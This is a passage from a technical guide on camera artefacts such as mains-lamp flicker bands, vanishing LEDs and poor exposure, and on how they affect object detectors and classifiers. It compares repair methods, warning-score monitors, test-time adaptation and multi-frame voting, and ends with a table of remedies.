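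More frames help only if the bands move between them. At 30 frames a second, the bands move under a 100 Hz lamp but not under a 120 Hz lamp. Three frames under the 120 Hz lamp therefore give the software no more information than one. At 28 frames a second, the 120 Hz bands move by about 29% of their spacing from one frame to the next.

Qu and colleagues also report that the software still performs poorly when the available frames do not together show the whole scene, as can happen when the flickering lamp is the only light. If the camera shakes badly, several frames may be no better than one. Moving objects are also difficult to handle because the network must distinguish changes in light from changes in position. Training on pictures with added motion reduced the ghosts but left the PSNR on motionless scenes almost unchanged at 30.6.

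### Why a better picture may not help the detector

PSNR is a poor guide to whether a repair helps a detector, because it weights every pixel equally. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 20 by 50 pixels in the example camera's picture and is 30 levels darker than the road. If the typical error elsewhere is 7.5 levels and the repair erases the pedestrian, the PSNR falls by only about 0.03 decibels. A drop that small would not show in a table of results, even though the detector could no longer find the pedestrian.

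Feldman and colleagues tested existing flare-removal methods that had improved picture quality in earlier work, and found that they did little for detectors. Correcting the wobble from turbulent air, however, did help detection. The benefit probably depends on whether the repair recovers information from other frames or only makes one damaged frame look more natural.

Qu and colleagues do not report detection scores, although they give detection as one reason for removing flicker. Anyone who wants to use their method should run the detector on flickering, repaired and flicker-free versions of the same photographs. If it finds 70 people in the flickering versions, 85 in the repaired ones and 90 in the flicker-free ones, the repair recovers 15 of the 20 people that flicker hid. The tester should also count new false alarms, because a network that fills in dark areas may add an object that was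 not there. Comparing the results with those of a detector trained directly on flickering images is also useful, because that detector needs no extra processing for each frame.

### Warning scores for classifiers

The rest of the system can use a warning score to decide when to distrust a model. The simplest score is the model's highest confidence in any label, which Lens also uses. Researchers have since developed more complex scores, mostly to recognise images of objects that were not in the training data.

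Baek and colleagues compared five such scores on the ImageNet-ES photographs, using EfficientNet-B0. A good score should accept the photographs the model labels correctly and reject the others. Maximum confidence and two later methods, ODIN and ReAct, did this consistently better than the newer ASH and ViM. ViM was the best of the five at recognising when an object was unfamiliar, but at the worst camera settings it accepted many photographs the model mislabelled.

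The reason is probably that a badly exposed dog is still a familiar object. ViM and similar methods detect internal features that do not fit the training classes. Bad exposure mostly removes features, and a nearly black picture may contain too few for any to seem unusual. Maximum confidence depends instead on how far the top label's score is above the others. When the details that distinguish a dog from a wolf disappear, the two labels tend to get similar scores and the confidence falls, whatever caused the loss.

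The experiments with Lens also support this. ResNet-18 labelled 73.8% of the screen photographs correctly when Lens chose them by confidence, but only 47% to 53% when Lens used one of four newer scores.

### Warning scores for detectors

Confidence works less well as a warning for detectors than for classifiers. A classifier always gives a label, so a fall in its confidence can serve as a warning. A detector that misses a pedestrian produces no box above the threshold for that pedestrian, just as it would if nobody were there. It may still be confident about a large car in the same picture.

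Becker and colleagues therefore built a monitor that judges the picture instead of the boxes. They attached a small network to the internal features of a detector and trained it on images with artificial faults such as blur, noise and compression. In training, two different photographs with the same combination of faults had to give similar outputs, while photographs with different faults had to give different ones. This teaches the network to respond to the fault and ignore the objects. The monitor then compares each new picture with the average output for clean pictures:

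warning score = 1 − cosine similarity to the clean average.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a clean picture scores close to 0. In the main experiments, the monitor runs beside an ordinary detector without changing its results.

The next table shows how well several warning scores separated altered COCO images from clean ones. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen altered image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50%.

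| Warning score | Mildest faults | Strongest faults |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a RetinaNet detector | 53% | 78% |
| Distance from clean images in an image-quality network (ARNIQA) | 74% | 86% |
| Statistics of the detector's internal activity | 64% | 86% |
| Becker and colleagues' monitor, with YOLOv10 | 89% | 97% |

The training faults were not identical to the test faults. Without further training, the monitor also scored 83% or more on five other image sets, including views from cars and drones, even for the mildest faults.

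The monitor did worse on real weather, separating clear scenes from heavy rain, heavy snow or dense fog with scores of 64% to 91%. Training on simulated weather raised the scores to between 72% and 97%. These figures may be optimistic, because the researchers removed pictures in which the weather was hard to see. None of the tests included flicker or rolling-shutter distortion. The monitor might miss a dark band across a fifth of the picture, because most of the picture would still be normal. Running the monitor on simulated bands would be a quick way to check.

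The operator sets the warning threshold using clean pictures from the camera in use. If 1% of clean frames score above the threshold, a camera at 30 frames a second gives about 18 false warnings a minute. Averaging the score over a second or two reduces false warnings but delays genuine ones. Becker and colleagues note that a new camera may need a new threshold, and that the monitor may need retraining for a different detector.

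A warning means only that the picture is unusual, and the detector may still be right. A noisy picture of a nearby lorry may cause a warning even though the detector finds the lorry easily, while a clean picture in which a pedestrian is hidden causes none. The system should therefore respond in ways that do little harm if they prove unnecessary, such as taking another picture at a different exposure, switching to a model trained for bad light or slowing the vehicle. It should stop the vehicle completely only on stronger evidence.

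Some faults are easier to detect by measuring them directly. Software can run the earlier check for clipped pixels on every frame. With a fixed camera at 30 frames a second, it can also detect moving bands from a 100 Hz lamp by dividing each row's average brightness by that row's average over three frames. The scene mostly cancels out, leaving a ripple that repeats every 667 rows on the example camera. Stationary bands cancel out too, so to find them the camera can occasionally take a frame with an 8.33-millisecond exposure, which the software compares with the normal frames.

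### Adapting the model during use

Test-time adaptation changes a model during use, using new, unlabelled images. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal values using averages from the training images. The simplest methods replace these averages with averages from recent images, or mix the two. The TENT method also adjusts the layers to make the model's answers more confident.

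Baek and colleagues tried three such methods on photographs taken with auto exposure. On the screen photographs, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 39.2% to between 30.7% and 34.2%. On the prints, it rose from 13.1% to between 15.8% and 20.0%. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy did not improve on either set. Methods designed for CLIP worked better. In Im and colleagues' tests, the best of seven raised CLIP's accuracy by about 9 percentage points on the screen photographs and 4 on the prints, but choosing a better camera setting with Lens helped several times as much.

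The comparison favours Lens because the dataset contains many photographs that auto exposure had already spoiled, and no change to the model can recover clipped detail. Adaptation might do better with a milder, constant fault, such as a slight colour shift from a new camera. The detector described earlier that adapts to its input beat its rivals on average on COCO-C, but software had added the faults to those images.

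Adaptation also creates a risk that the other remedies avoid, because it changes the model after testing. In a warehouse, the model may adjust its averages to empty aisles overnight, just before the morning shift. TENT can make a model more confident in its mistakes because it has no labels to correct them. An operator who uses adaptation should regularly test the adapted model on a fixed set of labelled pictures and restore the original if the score falls.

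### Combining the results of several frames

A system can also wait for several frames before deciding whether an object is there. This works well if mistakes in different frames are independent. Suppose a detector misses a person in 20% of frames and falsely reports one in 1%. The table compares two rules for combining five frames.

| Rule | Person missed | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 20% | 1% |
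| At least three of five frames | 5.8% | 0.001% |
| At least one of five frames | 0.03% | 4.9% |

A majority vote reduces both kinds of mistake, but it is the wrong rule for a lamp that looks dark in most images. The 90 Hz LED from the earlier example appears lit in 19% of images at an exposure of 1 millisecond. Even if every frame caught the lamp at a random moment, it would look lit in at least three of five frames only 5% of the time, so the vote would usually reject the few correct frames as errors.

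Accepting a single sighting is better, but still fails if the lamp stays dark for many frames. At 30 frames a second, if the 90 Hz lamp is dark in the first frame, it is dark in every frame, and no voting rule can recover it. A 91 Hz lamp stays dark for about 0.8 seconds at a time. A system could remember each sighting for longer than that, but it would then take just as long to detect that a red light had really gone out, and a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres in 0.8 seconds.

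Changing when the camera takes its pictures is more effective than changing the voting rule. At 28 frames a second, the camera catches the 90 Hz lamp at a different point in its cycle in each of 14 consecutive frames, and the lamp looks lit in two or three of them. But it would catch an 84 Hz lamp at the same point every time, so no fixed frame rate works for every lamp. Adding a random delay of up to one flicker cycle before each frame makes the sightings nearly independent. The chance of missing the 90 Hz lamp for 20 frames in a row is then about 1.5%, instead of 81%. Kühr and colleagues list randomised readout among the defences against deliberate flicker, for a similar reason. The random delays make the time between frames slightly uneven, so software that measures speed needs the exact time of each frame.

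### Choosing a remedy

| Artefact | First remedy | Next remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands from mains lamps | Expose for one full flicker cycle | Flicker-free lamps, or flicker removal from several frames | Motion blur; new lamps or more computation |
| LEDs that vanish | A sensor that reduces LED flicker | Random frame timing, with each sighting remembered briefly | A new camera; slower response when a lamp goes out |
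| Leaning or bent objects | A sensor with a faster readout | A global shutter | A new camera, perhaps with fewer pixels |
| Motion blur | More light and a shorter exposure | Training on short simulated blur | Lighting; stronger bands if the lamps flicker |
| Noise | More light | Training on realistic dark images | Lighting; preparing the training images |
| Picture too dark or too bright | A setting chosen with labelled test scenes | Automatic search for a setting | Labelling; several frames for each search |
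| Clipping near bright lights | A shorter exposure | A multi-exposure mode | Noise in dark areas; ghosts and trouble with pulsing lamps |
| Flare | Clean, shade or move the lens | Training with added lights | A changed view; possible false alarms |
| False stripes from the sensor | A slightly blurring filter or focus setting | A sensor with more pixels | Lost detail; a new camera |
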